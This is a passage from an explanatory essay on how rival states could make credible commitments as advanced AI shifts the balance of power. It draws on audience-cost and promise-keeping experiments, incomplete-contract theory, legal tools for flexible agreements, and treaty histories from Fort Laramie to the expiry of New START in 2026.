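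The host might also hesitate to punish a powerful country. A 2015 UN Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear programme addressed a similar problem by making the penalty automatic. If a participant in the nuclear agreement reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could not use its veto to protect Iran. An escrow agreement could adopt the same rule, but destroying chips is harder to undo than reimposing sanctions. With the error rates assumed in the earlier inspection example, only a third of alarms were real, so a rule that acted on every alarm would punish about two honest parties for each cheat.

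Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today, and they don't claim that it should. They are more hopeful about partial measures, because a rival that doubts an American advantage is coming needs less reassurance to stay at peace. A bond might then be useful even if it were too small to deter every possible president. But the protection weakens as evidence of a real advantage accumulates.

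### Would anyone punish a broken promise?

Governments can give themselves something to lose by making a commitment in public. If voters punish a leader for breaking it, the leader suffers what political scientists call audience costs. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of these costs. Its survey experiments found that, in a wide range of situations, people judged a president more harshly for making a threat and backing down than for never making it. Voters may punish even a leader they like. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment from the weeks before Donald Trump first took office, which found that Republicans and Democrats would punish him equally for an empty threat.

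The evidence that voters punish leaders for breaking their word is weaker for promises of restraint, which matter most here, than for threats. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if voters care about consistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Its survey experiment found that Americans did disapprove more of such a president, but a later replication didn't find the effect.

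Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, also objects that knowing voters punish inconsistency isn't enough to predict what a leader will do, because going to war is politically damaging too. The same is true of restraint. A president who secured a great advantage for the country by breaking a promise might lose support for the breach but gain much more for the result. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when the United States appeared to benefit.

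A country that breaks a promise might also lose trust abroad. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment in which 1,515 American adults read that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. For China, this information lowered the share who thought they would believe the country's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the share fell by 5 points, which could have been due to chance. But the information did not make respondents significantly less willing to work with either government. A country that breaks its word may therefore find it harder to make believable promises, while others continue to deal with it where their interests coincide.

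A public commitment reassures a rival only if the rival expects the leader to suffer for breaking it. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this expectation with 1,404 Americans. Participants read about a foreign country that wanted a US military base removed from a neighbouring state. In some versions its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in others the leader made no threat. Participants expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The expected fall was 27 points in a democracy and 30 in a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant.

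The result suggests that an autocratic government can also bind itself by making a commitment publicly, at least in the eyes of ordinary Americans. But leaders may think differently. Takei and colleagues note that historians have found little sign that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave much weight to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis, even though John F. Kennedy had committed himself on television. Surveys about hypothetical crises also can't show how much disapproval a leader would accept for a very large prize.

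Audience costs are probably most useful early on, when the gain from breaking a promise is modest and the leader still needs voters and allies. Patell and Guest expect some audience costs to remain even for a state that no longer needs allies, because a state that could simply outgrow its rivals might rather be admired than rule a hostile world. They don't think this would be enough to make its promise credible.

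### Promises that people keep without a penalty

People sometimes keep promises when nobody can punish them or even find out. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied this in *Promises and Partnership* with a game for two players, A and B. If A stays out, each gets $5. If A joins in, B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 unless it comes up 1. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a 1. A selfish B always takes the $14, so A stays out if A expects B to be selfish.

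In some sessions, B could first send A a handwritten message. This should make no difference among purely selfish people, but cooperation was much more common when B promised to roll the die. Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation was that B feels guilty about disappointing A, and guiltier the more B thinks A was counting on the money. A promise raises A's expectations, which gives B more reason to keep it. Keeping it means giving up $4. If B thinks A is 80% sure that B will roll, A expects about $8, so B keeps the promise if each dollar of A's disappointment feels worse than losing 50 cents. If B thinks A is only 40% sure, each dollar must feel worse than losing $1.

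*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment under a double-blind procedure and got statistically indistinguishable results, so the players weren't merely trying to impress the researchers. The form of the promise mattered more. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), when players could send only a ready-made promise instead of their own words, people behaved much as they did with no message at all. Standard phrases in a communiqué may be similarly weak, although diplomats choose theirs under very different conditions.

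Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, asked whether people care about the other person's expectations or about their own word. In his experiment, 192 students in Germany exchanged messages in pairs, and most promised to roll the die if they got the choice. Chance then decided who would choose. Half of the choosers were moved to a new partner, who didn't know about the switch. The new partner had often received the same promise from someone else, and the choosers could read those earlier messages, so they knew what the partner expected.

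Choosers who had promised and stayed with the same partner rolled 73% of the time. Those who had promised but were switched to a partner who had received someone else's promise rolled only 54% of the time, although they thought their new partners expected the roll almost as strongly. Choosers who hadn't promised and stayed with the same partner rolled 52% of the time. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own word, and that the effect of promises doesn't come only from the expectations they create.

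The result is discouraging for agreements that must outlast a government. The reassigned students inherited a promise that someone else had made, much as a new president does, and they honoured it hardly more often than students who had promised nothing. Each new leader could therefore repeat the promise personally and in public. This is an inference from a small laboratory game, but renewing a promise takes little effort.

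Applying these findings to states is risky. Students who kept their promises gave up €4, while a government might give up control over its rivals. Officials also act for their citizens rather than for themselves, and may feel that they owe them more than they owe a foreign state. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut and colleagues (2003) reviewed many experiments and found that groups were generally more competitive with each other than individuals were. Even in Vanberg's most favourable case, 27% of promisers took the money. Personal honour may help a negotiator to interpret an ambiguous clause fairly, but it is weak protection when breaking a promise could decide a country's future.

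### Handing over power instead of promising

A party can also give others the power to take what it would otherwise only promise to pay. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made this argument about England in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings often forced their subjects to lend them money and repaid it late or not at all. In 1672, Charles II suspended payments on much of his debt. Lenders could do little about this, so the Crown could borrow only small sums, often at high rates.

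After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and the king could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. Many of the government's lenders sat in Parliament or had friends there. Because the Crown had lost the power to cheat its lenders, it could borrow more and at lower interest rates. According to North and Weingast, the government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The rate it paid on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

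Other historians dispute how much the new institutions did. Gregory Clark found that returns on land and other private investments hardly changed around 1688, which suggests that property was already fairly secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades and followed wars more closely than reforms. David Stasavage argued that lenders trusted Parliament most when it was controlled by the Whigs, who had closer ties to them. On his account, handing power to an assembly helps only while the people who benefit from the promise have enough influence there.

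*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, uses similar reasoning to argue that European elites gave more people the vote in the nineteenth century because they feared revolution. An elite could have offered higher spending on the poor, but it could also have withdrawn that offer once the danger passed. Suppose a revolution would be worth 20 to the poor and can succeed only this year. A payment of 5 this year, followed by nothing, won't prevent it. If the vote lets the poor secure 3 every year, it is worth 30 to them at a discount factor of 0.9, so they accept it instead of revolting.

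Britain's Reform Act of 1832 is one of their main cases. It raised the electorate from about 490,000 to about 800,000 after serious unrest. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck later found that constituencies closer to the rural riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect reformers, which supports the theory. But the Act still left most working men without a vote, so it can hardly have given the poor control over taxes. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued instead that much of the elite wanted a wider vote because politicians would then spend less on favours and more on public services such as sanitation. If they are right, some elites extended the vote without needing to make any promise credible.

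Both theories also leave open why the old rulers don't take their power back. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that elites sometimes do, through a coup. A transfer of power makes it harder for the elite to break its promise, because it now has to seize power openly, whereas before it could just stop paying. North and Weingast gave much weight to the fact that England's Parliament had already removed two kings and could threaten to remove another. The transfer in England lasted partly because Parliament could defend the power it had received.

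A leading state could imitate such transfers by giving a rival its own advanced chips, or by sharing a data centre that neither country can operate alone. The rival would then depend less on the leader's later generosity. But as with any concession that shifts power, too large a transfer could leave the leader afraid of what the rival might do later. The transfer would have to happen before either side had a decisive strategic advantage, since a leader with that much power could take back whatever it had given.

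## Writing terms for a future nobody can describe

Bonds and transfers of power can back only the terms the parties wrote down. An agreement signed before an intelligence explosion might divide future computing power but leave out some resource that turns out to matter more. Gaps like this make a contract incomplete. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) explains that they are hard to avoid because the parties often can't describe future situations clearly enough for a court to verify later which one has occurred.

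Somebody then has to decide what happens in the gaps. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls how he and Sanford Grossman came to see who decides as the central question. In the theory they published in 1986, owning something means having the right to decide how to use it in any situation the contract doesn't cover.

### The hold-up problem

In Hart's main example, a power plant opens next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, high-ash coal turns out to be cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The contract doesn't mention ash, so the mine can deliver this coal and demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. Bringing coal from elsewhere would cost the plant too much. This is the hold-up problem, and an owner who foresees it may build the plant somewhere less convenient to avoid depending on one mine.

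Suppose one party must spend 60 to create a joint value of 100, which the two parties will later bargain over and split evenly. By then the 60 is already spent, so the investor can't get a larger share by threatening to withhold it. It expects to get only 50 back, so it doesn't invest, and the parties miss a net gain of 40.

A state or company that halts a project in return for a share of later benefits is in the same position. It might lose 60 in sales and progress by halting, which spares both sides a dangerous race. If the agreement promises only "fair access" to the benefits, the parties will bargain over what that means after the halting party has already lost the 60. That party might not even get half, because halting has weakened it.

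Foreign investors face this problem too. A government that wants a mine may offer a company 70% of the profits to dig one. Once the mine is dug, the company can't move it, so the government can raise taxes until the company earns just enough to keep it open. Power can also shift away from the investor's home country. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a guide to legal tools for agreements about advanced AI, mentions companies that obtained extremely favourable terms in their home countries' colonies. After independence, the new governments regarded renegotiation as a legitimate part of decolonisation.

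One remedy is to pay the investor in advance. In the example, any payment between 10 and 50 leaves both parties better off, and a payment of 30 gives each a net gain of 20. But Hart points out that this works only if the contract can specify the investment. A government could pay a rival to close a particular data centre, but paying the rival to stop a line of research would be much riskier, because the rival could take the money and continue in secret.

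The power plant could also buy the mine, which would give it the right to decide what coal to dig. The mine's manager would then have less reason to look for improvements, since the new owner could take the gains. The purchase would achieve little if only the manager could run the mine. Similarly, a right to use a rival's data centre is worth little if only the rival's engineers can train models there.

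A third protection comes from Hart's work with John Moore on loans. A borrower can't bargain a debt down below what the lender would get by seizing the borrower's assets, so assets that keep their value can support longer loans. A party that halts an AI project could similarly keep its chips and staff ready to restart. If restarting would be worth 40 to it, the other side can't push the halted party's share below 40. But AI chips age quickly. If the value of restarting halves every year, it falls from 40 to 10 in two years, so the halted party should insist on early payment.

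In theory, a clever contract could avoid some of these difficulties. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole designed one that makes a party reveal its true costs. Suppose the mine's manager claims that digging the coal costs 40, and the plant replies that it costs only 30. The manager pays a large fine to a third party and gets an offer to supply the coal at 35. If she accepts, she must have lied, since she would lose money at a cost of 40. The plant then receives her fine. If she refuses, the plant pays a fine instead. Knowing this, she tells the truth from the start. Hart knows of no real contract that uses such a scheme, and concludes that real parties aren't fully rational. Negotiators should therefore be wary of clauses that work only if everyone follows a long chain of reasoning.

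### Uncertainty, indeterminacy and unfamiliarity

O'Keefe distinguishes three ways the parties may not know the future. With uncertainty, they know what could happen but not what will, as with a coin toss. With indeterminacy, they don't even know the possible outcomes. If a bag contains a die with an unknown number of sides, nobody can tell whether a 7 is possible. Unfamiliarity can exist even when the outcome is certain. A traveller who knows she is going to Uzbekistan but has never been there may not know what to pack.

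If uncertainty is the only problem, the parties can write terms for each outcome, as long as there aren't too many. Two governments could agree on shares for three cases: the first leads in AI, the second leads, or neither does. But ten separate yes-or-no questions would produce 1,024 combinations. The governments might also overlook a case in which a company held most of the power, which would be a problem of indeterminacy. Even if they correctly predicted an economy run mostly by machines, they might not know which resources would be worth having in it.

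O'Keefe's main conclusion is that the parties may need to bind themselves now to decisions that someone will make later, with better knowledge, under standards the parties set when they sign. He describes five legal tools for this.

### How each legal tool works, and how a stronger party could exploit it

An option is a right to accept an offer later. In a standard legal example, A offers B a piece of land for $5,000, and B pays $100 so that A can't withdraw the offer for thirty days. B can use the time to learn more. A weaker state might similarly buy the right to purchase a number of AI chips at a fixed price. But the parties must know at signing what the option will cover. The seller also has more reason to break its word as the option becomes more valuable. If the fixed price is $5,000 per chip and the chips rise in value to $50,000, the seller gains $45,000 on each one it refuses to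 hand over. A stronger party that holds the option can also do harm by using it only when the deal has turned out badly for the other side.

Impossibility doctrines release a party when an event destroys a basic assumption of the contract. If a fire destroys a grain elevator, the builder who was repairing it no longer has to finish. Higher costs usually don't release a party. If a shipowner agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran at a flat rate and the Suez Canal then closes, lengthening the voyage from 10,000 to 13,000 miles, the shipowner must still deliver at the agreed price. Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield argued that the loss should fall on whoever was better able to prevent it or insure against it. For AI, this will often be the leading developer, which knows most about what its systems might do.

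Treaty law has a similar rule on fundamental changes of circumstances, which the leading party might use as an excuse to leave once it had won. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave on this ground only if the parties didn't foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. A state can't rely on a change that its own breach caused, or use the rule to escape a treaty that sets a boundary. Drafters can make the excuse harder to use by writing that one party may pull far ahead and that the terms will still apply, since nobody could then call the event unforeseen. According to the legal scholarship that O'Keefe cites, no state has ever won a court case with this rule, and there is no clear example of it succeeding in diplomacy. A weaker party stuck with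 senseless terms therefore shouldn't expect much help from it either.

Broad standards, such as "best efforts" or "due professional skill", let the parties leave the details until they know the circumstances. A common example is the force majeure clause, which suspends a party's duties during events that it could neither control nor overcome. American courts need something to measure a standard against. One court enforced a promise to market books with professional skill because the publishing industry had its own standards. Another refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, because the court had no objective way to judge their efforts. A promise to take "reasonable precautions" with a new kind of AI might be unenforceable for the same reason. If the promise were between states, the stronger one could act on its own interpretation.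 A list of examples, or a reference to a published technical standard, would leave it less room for interpretation.

A renegotiation clause requires the parties to talk again when something specified happens. A 1994 model oil and gas contract with Qatar, for example, requires talks to restore the contract's "economic equilibrium" if new laws affect the contractor's finances. This protects an investor that has already spent its money. But some tribunals have held that a duty to negotiate isn't a duty to agree, so a party that is growing stronger can negotiate without agreeing and wait. The legal scholar Klaus Peter Berger thinks such clauses usually imply that neither party may create a fait accompli during the talks. In an AI agreement, this could mean pausing large training runs until the talks end.

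The parties can also let someone else decide. An expert can quickly settle a technical question or a valuation. A dispute board, usually three neutral experts, follows a project from the start. Arbitrators work more like a private court. Ordinary courts will enforce their decisions directly, whereas an expert's decision may need a further ruling first. A stronger party might refuse to appoint anyone, so the contract should name an outside body that can fill the post. Naming the expert in advance is usually a mistake, since that person may have died or acquired a conflict of interest by the time a dispute arises. But if no stronger power backs the decision, the losing side can ignore it, whether the arbitrator is a person or an AI system.

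O'Keefe has faced the objection that flexible terms could make things worse, because the winner of an AI race is the party whose earlier promises others most need to enforce. He replied that the tools determine what the parties owe under the contract without changing it. He also accepted that a powerful party could sometimes abuse flexibility so badly that fixed terms would be better. An agreement can combine fixed and flexible terms, for example by guaranteeing each party at least 20% of the benefits and letting a board divide the rest.

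### Time limits and exits in treaties

Governments often deal with an unknown future by limiting how long they are bound. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos found that the typical agreement in a random sample had a limited duration. Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones had an end date. This finding seems to contradict the common view that states make their promises credible by tying their hands.

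Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, explains time limits as insurance against events that would change what an agreement is worth to a state. Her model predicts that states will use time limits more when the future is more uncertain and when they dislike risk more, and less when the limits are burdensome. She tested these predictions on a random sample of agreements and found strong support. In an earlier model, presented in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, states don't know at first who will gain more from cooperating, but learn from experience. The more uncertain they are, the more they prefer a short agreement followed by renegotiation. Random variation in the results makes renegotiation less attractive, presumably because the parties learn less from those results.

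*Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing laws and institutions, as well as uncertainty, affect how long states bind themselves. Time limits may also speed up negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as agreements with an end date and other short-term agreements. This fits Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over terms they expect to last, but states may also choose open-ended terms for subjects that are already hard to negotiate.

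An escape clause lets a government suspend its promises temporarily without ending the agreement. It is most useful when governments can't predict the pressure they will face at home. A government should have to pay to use it. Suppose that a year's suspension gains a government 10 in an ordinary year and 40 in a domestic crisis. If it must pay 20 to suspend, it will use the clause only in a crisis. Like a fixed bond, a fixed payment stops discouraging unnecessary use as the gain grows. If the gain in an ordinary year rises to 30, the government will use the clause every year.

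Exit clauses can also delay a government's withdrawal. Donald Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. But no member could withdraw in the first three years, and leaving took another year's notice (Huikuri 2023). The withdrawal therefore took effect only on 4 November 2020, a day after the presidential election, and Joe Biden brought the United States back 107 days later. The delay let voters replace the government that wanted to leave. It would have achieved less if leaving could have brought a lasting advantage within four years, and a government can also stop complying without giving notice. States have also used exit clauses in arms treaties.

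According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to become more powerful gives something up when it accepts terms that make an agreement harder to leave. A likely leader therefore has a reason to resist such terms, and its rivals may have to offer concessions elsewhere to get them. This is another reason to negotiate while nobody knows who will lead.

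### Renegotiating after power has shifted

Forethought considers a deal that great powers would make in stages. The first agreement might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, and the parties would negotiate the rest near the end of that period. This limits the damage from a bad first deal, which is a real danger if leaders don't fully understand or trust the AI advice they receive. But the second deal may reflect a much less equal balance of power.

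Suppose the parties can share 100 if they agree, and each gets what it could obtain without an agreement plus half of whatever the agreement adds:

| Situation | Leader without a deal | Rival without a deal | Leader's share | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| After power has shifted | 70 | 5 | 82.5 | 17.5 |
| The same, but the leader owes the rival 32.5 if talks fail | 37.5 | 37.5 | 50 | 50 |
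| A larger shift, with the same payment | 57.5 | 34.5 | 61.5 | 38.5 |

The payment in the third row follows O'Keefe's suggestion that the party with the advantage should have to pay heavily if talks fail. The payment restores an even split only if it equals half the gap between what the two could get alone. Because that gap can change after signing, a fixed payment can turn out too small, as in the last row, where the leader could get 90 alone and the rival 2. It can also be too large. If the leader owed 60 after the first shift, the rival would get 77.5 of the 100. The payment affects the talks only if a bond or some outside power makes the leader pay.

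The same formula shows what each side stands to gain from racing before a known expiry date. Each party's share is 50 plus half of what it could get alone, minus half of what its rival could get alone. Suppose each could get 20 alone at signing, and either can spend 6 on a programme that raises its own figure to 40 by the expiry date. If only one side does so, it spends 6 to gain 10 in the new deal. If both do, the shares stay at 50 and each has wasted 6. A new agreement would then add only 20 to what they could get alone combined, compared with 60 before, so they would also have less to lose if the talks collapsed.

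A review date avoids part of this problem if the old terms remain in force until the parties agree to change them. A party that has grown stronger then gains no advantage in the talks unless it is prepared to break the agreement. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible. But a party that benefits from outdated terms can block any change.

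Thirty years would be far too long to wait to review an agreement about AI, and any fixed date might come too late. The parties could instead tie reviews to measurable events. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found similar triggers in venture capital contracts, which often give investors control of a start-up if its earnings or net worth fall below an agreed level. An AI agreement could require a review when any party's systems pass a specified test. Inspectors would have to run the test, because a party that feared the review might hide its results.

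### Private deals over future wealth

Individuals and companies can normally ask a court to enforce their contracts, but this is harder for contracts about future wealth. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob have an even chance of both ending up with 100 units of resources or both ending up with 10. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob cares about the order of magnitude of what he has. Bob promises Annie 30 units if they become rich, and she promises him 8 if they don't. The deal raises Annie's average from 55 units to 66. Bob will have either 70 or 18 units, and he values that gamble as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6 without the deal.

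If each owns 10 units today, Annie can place her 8 in escrow, but Bob doesn't yet have 30 units to deposit. He can only promise to hand over future income, and courts may not enforce that promise. In most common-law countries, such as England and the United States, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. Even when the income is guaranteed, the law restricts such deals to protect people from their own bad decisions.

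The deals people can make therefore depend on how they come to own the new wealth. If governments auction it, as the United States did with rights to use radio frequencies, people can bet money they already have and use their winnings to buy it. If governments give everyone an equal claim, today's savings may be tiny compared with the new wealth, so large deals would have to rely on future income. If nobody may sell the claims, people can trade only their influence over how governments use the resources, and selling votes is illegal in most democracies.

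Early deals could also be unwise. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and didn't know how share markets worked, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small group of insiders became extremely rich.

Forethought suggests requiring people to pass a test of whether they understand a deal before they sign it. Courts can already cancel contracts that someone signed under duress or by mistake, but not merely because a person showed poor judgement. Forethought would consider wider grounds, and also suggests that the parties could agree on a future AI model to decide whether their deal was badly conceived. But whoever loses has a reason to claim that the deal was a mistake, so whoever judges it would have to consider only what the parties could have known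 when they signed.

Another proposal is to limit how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their future resources. This is easier to apply than a test of wisdom and limits the damage from the worst decisions, but it also rules out many good deals. If the limit applied in both of Annie and Bob's possible futures, she could promise him only 1 unit if they stayed poor, and he would lose most of his insurance. Forethought also mentions restricting some uses of the resources people win, such as building weapons.

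The Russian case favours a limit over a test, because a limit would have left most citizens with most of their vouchers. A test would not have helped a family that understood what its vouchers might be worth but needed the money that week.

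## What states did with their promises when power shifted

No court protects states from a bad bargain the way courts can protect citizens. Several well-known promises between states failed within a few decades, but they are well known partly because they failed, so they are better evidence of how such promises fail than of how often they fail.

### The Black Hills

In 1868, the United States ended a two-year war with the Lakota by signing the Treaty of Fort Laramie. It agreed to abandon its forts along a road to the Montana goldfields and to set aside a large reservation, including the Black Hills in what is now South Dakota, for the Lakota's "absolute and undisturbed use". Any later sale of the land would be invalid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it.

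These terms were clear, and either side could easily see a breach. But the balance of power soon changed. A railway across the continent opened in 1869, which helped the army move troops and supplies. Hunters were also wiping out the buffalo that the Lakota lived on. In 1874, an army expedition found gold in the hills. At first the government sent soldiers to remove miners, and in 1875 it offered the Lakota $6 million for the land, which they refused. That November, President Ulysses Grant and his advisers privately decided to stop keeping the miners out. War followed in 1876, and Congress voted to withhold food from the Lakota until they gave up the hills. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed an agreement to give up the hills, but Congress took the land in 1877.

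In 1868, the government's main reason to keep its promise was the Lakota's ability to fight. Gold gave it a stronger motive to break the promise just as that ability was declining, and the Lakota had no other way to punish a breach. The treaty also made them more vulnerable, because many came to depend on the food rations it provided. A weaker party should be wary of any agreement that leaves it relying on the stronger one for necessities.

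Congress first allowed the Lakota to sue over the breach in 1920, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus interest from 1877, about $105 million in total. The Lakota have refused the money because they want the land. An official in 1877 with an annual discount factor of 0.9 would have valued a $105 million penalty due in 103 years at about $2,000.

### The naval limits of 1922

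In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to keep their battleship fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. They also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. These limits held for 14 years without inspectors, although Japan and Italy built some cruisers above the agreed weight.

Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation, accepted the ratio because he thought Japan couldn't afford a race against a far richer country. Three-fifths of the American fleet was more than Japan could expect without a treaty. His opponents in the navy wanted at least 70%. They gained influence after Japan accepted further limits in 1930, and the armed forces gained more power after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of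 1936. Japan's navy was already designing battleships of nearly twice the permitted size.

Japan was still too weak to win a naval arms race. In 1940 the US Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70%, which Japan could not match. Katō's calculation remained sound, but he had died in 1923, and leaders who planned to expand in Asia expected little from future cooperation with the United States and Britain. The best explanation is therefore that Japan's decision-makers had come to value the agreement less, not that power had shifted.

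Leaving the Washington Naval Treaty gave Japan only a small head start. A battleship took about four years to build, so the notice period gave the other navies time to plan their response. Britain, the United States and Japan all began building new battleships in 1937.

### Hong Kong's fifty years

In a 1984 joint declaration with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its economic system, courts and freedoms for 50 years after the 1997 handover. Britain was in a weak position from the start because its lease on about nine-tenths of the land ran out in 1997 and it could not have defended the rest. The two governments also gave no court or other outside body the power to judge a breach.

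China had its own reasons to keep the promise. In 1997, Hong Kong's economy was about 18% the size of mainland China's, and much of the mainland's foreign investment came through the territory. Chinese leaders also hoped that Taiwan would accept a similar arrangement. By 2020, Hong Kong's economy was less than 3% the size of the mainland's. China's economy had grown from a little more than half the size of Britain's in 1984 to more than five times as large in 2020.

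In 2017, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the Sino-British Joint Declaration on Hong Kong a historical document with no practical significance. In 2020, after huge protests in Hong Kong, Beijing imposed a national security law without going through the local legislature. In 2021, it cut the legislature's directly elected seats from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90. Britain declared that China was in continuing breach of the agreement. China denies this and says Britain has had no right to supervise Hong Kong since 1997.

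Britain offered residence to millions of people from Hong Kong, and the United States imposed sanctions on officials, but these measures were small relative to China's economy. Hong Kong's wealth had given China a reason to keep its promises, but that wealth mattered less as China's economy grew. The protests also affected the timing, because they made Chinese leaders see more to gain from taking control. A different leadership might have responded less harshly.

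### What the Budapest Memorandum did not guarantee

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic pressure against it. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

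The Budapest Memorandum didn't oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because they used "guarantees" for promises to defend allies, although the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that means guarantees. The signatories promised to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, only if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. For other disputes, they promised to consult. When Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, Russia stayed away. Russia clearly broke the memorandum, but the United States and Britain could let Ukraine lose territory without breaking it.

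Like the party that performs first in Hobbes's bargain, Ukraine gave up warheads it couldn't get back in return for restraint that Russia could end at any time. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons, because no other state would give it a meaningful guarantee against Russia. But Moscow controlled the launch codes, Ukraine would have struggled to maintain the warheads, and keeping them would have isolated a very poor country. Ukraine also received reactor fuel and American aid, which nobody could take back later.

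Russia has since suffered heavily for its breach through sanctions and the weapons that Western countries have sent to Ukraine. Nobody had committed to these measures in 1994, so the prospect of them did little to deter Russia. The memorandum's main weakness was that it specified no penalty for a breach. A commitment to supply arms after any invasion would have given Russia a consequence to consider before it attacked, though the United States and Britain might have refused to make one.

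### How three nuclear treaties ended

Treaties between the United States and Moscow had more behind them than Ukraine's memorandum, because each side could retaliate with its own weapons. Three of them still ended:

| Treaty | What it limited | How it ended | American reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | The United States left in 2002 after six months' notice | Threats from smaller states with missiles |
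| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States left in 2019 after six months' notice | Russian cheating, and China's missiles |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads (1,550 each) and the missiles and bombers that carry them (700 each) | It expired in February 2026 | A limit on Russia alone left out China |

The United States could leave the ABM Treaty with few immediate consequences because power had shifted. The treaty had lasted 30 years partly because each side expected the other to answer new defences with more missiles, and by 2001 Russia was too poor to do this on a large scale. Russia called the American decision a mistake. It declared itself no longer bound by the START II arms treaty, but it had agreed to further cuts in warheads only weeks before. Its stronger response came in 2018, when Vladimir Putin presented several new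 weapons for evading American defences and described them as an answer to the withdrawal.

Detecting violations was part of the problem with the INF Treaty. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and American officials later dated Russia's first tests of a banned missile to the late 2000s. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, and Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of breaches. The United States left the treaty in 2019, about a decade after the first tests. It could tolerate the delay because one new type of missile didn't give Russia a decisive lead. China, which had never joined the treaty, had also built a large force of missiles in the banned range, which gave both the United States and Russia a reason to want their own back.

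New START ended on schedule. According to The Moscow Times (2026), the treaty allowed only one five-year extension. The parties used it in 2021, so they knew the final date five years ahead. Under strict backward induction, the agreement would have collapsed early, but the limits mostly held. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. paNOW reported that when Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, he still promised to respect the caps. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites an American compliance report, which found that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly above it. A few extra warheads would have gained Russia little, since the United States could have loaded more warheads onto missiles it already had.

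### What has replaced New START

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American answer (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Hours later, Trump called for a new treaty instead of an extension, but nothing had replaced New START by late October 2026.

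Early reports disagreed about whether there was an informal deal. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. But when a journalist asked whether the United States and Russia had a temporary agreement to keep New START's limits, the White House spokeswoman replied "Not to my knowledge", according to The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026). A six-month deal would have run out in August anyway. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, for the first time since the 1970s the two countries have no arms control treaty, no unspoken understanding and no talks on a new agreement. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war remain in force, but they don't limit arsenals.

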